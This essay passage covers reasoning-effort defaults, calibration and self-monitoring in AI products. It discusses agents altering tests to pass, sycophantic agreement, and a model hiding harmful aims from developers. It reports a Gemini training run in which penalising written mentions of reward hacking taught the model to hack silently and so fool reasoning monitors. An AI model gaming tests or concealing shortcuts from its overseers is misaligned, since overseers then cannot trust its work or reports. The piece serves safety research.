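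The router increased the use of reasoning. According to Altman's figures, reported by The Decoder, the share of users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. A router saves computation only when it replaces reasoning that people would otherwise have requested, and few free users had been requesting any. So for free users, the router mostly added cost without adding revenue.

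In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and those on Go, its cheapest paid plan. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, their default became GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI kept automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers, and told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. OpenAI also had a financial reason for the change, since reasoning costs more to run and these users pay a flat fee or nothing, so the decision alone doesn't show how much cost mattered.

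The router also had a safety function. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started testing it as a way to send sensitive and emotional conversations to models designed to take extra care (Willison reproduces the statement). According to The Decoder, the December change removed this protection along with the rest of the automatic switching. A company that manages cost and safety with one mechanism can weaken safety when it cuts costs.

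Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is better documented. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company set the default effort to high for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For some users, the model then thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and it let subscribers do more within their usage limits. The company made medium the default on March 4.

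Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 it reversed the switch to medium as the default, and it later called that switch "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported that the company also planned to test high effort as the default for business customers, despite the extra tokens and delay.

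Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) covered the complaints at the time, and Anthropic found two causes besides the lower default. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested the word limits for weeks without finding any harm. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

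None of these decisions required a model to become better at judging its own work. A company can save computation by changing one default, which is much easier than training a model to recognise when more reasoning would help. But Anthropic's high setting wasted time on some requests, while users found its medium setting too weak for others. A uniform level can't fix both problems, so companies still have a commercial reason to want a model that chooses well how much effort to spend on each request within that level.

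### Reliable agents and confident answers

Accurate confidence estimates are most valuable when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a company earns $5 for each job its agent does correctly and pays $50 to repair each mistake. If the agent gets 90 of 100 jobs right, the company loses $50. Now suppose the agent hands a person the 15 jobs it is least sure of, including eight of the ten it would have got wrong. The agent then completes 83 jobs correctly and makes two mistakes, which leaves the company $315 to pay that person.

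Companies can also meet this demand with outside checks. In OpenAI's automatic review, a separate agent checks for risks such as leaked data and destructive deletions, then decides whether the working agent may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally operates. 凤凰网 reports that this review used to take 2% to 10% of a subscriber's allowance and that OpenAI made it free in October 2026. According to OpenAI, automatic review interrupts work for human approval about one two-hundredth as often as manual review. The reviewer can still make mistakes, but a company may pay for better checking of this kind without improving the working agent's knowledge of itself.

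Developers' incentives are weaker in ordinary conversation. A user notices immediately when a chatbot says it doesn't know, but may never discover that a confident answer was wrong. So an honest model can look less useful than one that guesses, and most popular benchmarks and many human raters also favour the model that guesses.

This pressure varies between products. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people saw a model as more accurate when it expressed its confidence faithfully. They also describe medical systems that should pass a case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts or important information is missing. A hospital that buys such a system can test for this. Chatbot users can't easily do the same, so companies may improve calibration first in products where the buyer measures mistakes.

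### The case that better self-monitoring would make models safer

According to an argument that circulated in 2026 among alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, these incentives are an opportunity. The argument starts from the many small habits people use to manage their thinking, such as doubting a convenient conclusion or returning to a step that felt wrong. These habits are so automatic that people rarely write them down, which may be why models learn them less well than grammar or facts. Developers have a commercial reason to teach models these habits, because better control makes models cheaper to run and more reliable. Plugins also let thousands of users try their own methods.

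The first hoped-for benefit is better research. AI companies plan to use models to help solve alignment problems, and a model that produces persuasive but mistaken work could lead researchers to trust an unsafe system, even without deliberate deception. A model that caught more of its own errors could read hundreds of papers and work out which arguments are responses to others. It could also give optimists and pessimists the same account of the evidence, whereas current models tend to lean toward whatever the user believes.

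How much better self-monitoring would reduce flattery depends on why the model flatters. Sometimes a model agrees with a false claim because it doesn't notice the mistake, and better monitoring should help with that. Other times it recognises the mistake but agrees anyway, because training rewarded answers that people liked. Suppose a model identifies 80 of 100 false claims when the question is neutral, but objects to only 50 when the user seems to believe them. If better monitoring raises the 80 to 90 and the model still objects to the same share of the false claims it identifies, it will leave about 44 unchallenged, compared with 50 before.

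Supporters of the argument accept that the motive to please will persist. They expect it to matter less as companies sell more systems that do work instead of making conversation, because customers of those systems care about correct results. That seems plausible for programming, where tests expose mistakes, but less so for alignment research, where there are no known answers to check against and a reader may reward a report for being agreeable.

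The other hoped-for benefit is more stable behaviour. A model may behave well in most situations but occasionally act against its instructions and most of its training. For example, a coding agent that can't make a program pass its tests might plan to alter the tests. If it compared that plan with what the user asked for, it might notice the conflict and stop.

Such checks could become more important if models keep memories between tasks, because a mistaken conclusion about what to pursue could then affect every later task. A model that examined the conclusion before saving it might keep the mistake from carrying over.

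This works only if the model's usual aims are good. A model with harmful aims could use the same skills to pursue them more consistently. It could also better predict which harmful actions would fail, and avoid the clumsy attempts that would have alerted its developers. Supporters of the argument accept this, and see better monitoring as one safeguard among several.

Supporters of the argument also concede that these skills would make AI more capable in general and could bring dangerous systems sooner. They argue that error-catching should improve faster than other abilities, because models that grow more powerful without it would be worse. But developers can't easily improve it in isolation, since a system that finds more of its own mistakes will also write better software and do better AI research. Supporters describe the overall benefit as probable, not certain, and add that a small acceleration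 could turn out to be disastrous.

The available evidence doesn't settle whether training a model to catch errors also makes it less likely to cheat. The studies of confidence and effort described so far mostly measure correct answers and token use. A useful experiment would train one model to catch errors in ordinary work, then give it and an untrained model of about the same ability tasks on which cheating would raise their scores. If the model trained to catch errors cheated less, that would be evidence that the training carries over to good conduct. If it only made fewer mistakes, the safety argument would be much weaker.

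### Training can change the words and leave the behaviour

Researchers running that experiment would need to look at what the models did as well as what they wrote. Google's work on Gemini 4 Argon shows why. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend, such as altering a test.

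According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the finished solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks with no mention of the shortcut rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

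A penalty for mentioning shortcuts can train a model to take them silently. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.7. The model then earns 0.3 for a shortcut it mentions, which is less than for an honest attempt, but still earns the full point for one it doesn't mention. Once the model happens to try a silent shortcut, reinforcement learning therefore favours it.

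If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this result to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

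If a developer trains self-monitoring with a judge that rewards reasoning traces for containing doubts, checks and promises to follow the rules, the model may learn to write those passages without changing its decisions. It is safer to reward the effects of monitoring, such as confidence that matches the result or a correction that fixes a real error, and to keep the judge from scoring the reasoning.

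The push for efficiency can also make cheating harder to detect, because a length penalty discourages every sentence of a model's reasoning, including one that would have revealed a shortcut. A developer who shortens a model's reasoning should therefore run the old and new versions on tasks with known opportunities to cheat, identify the cheating from the finished work, and count how often each version's reasoning mentions it.
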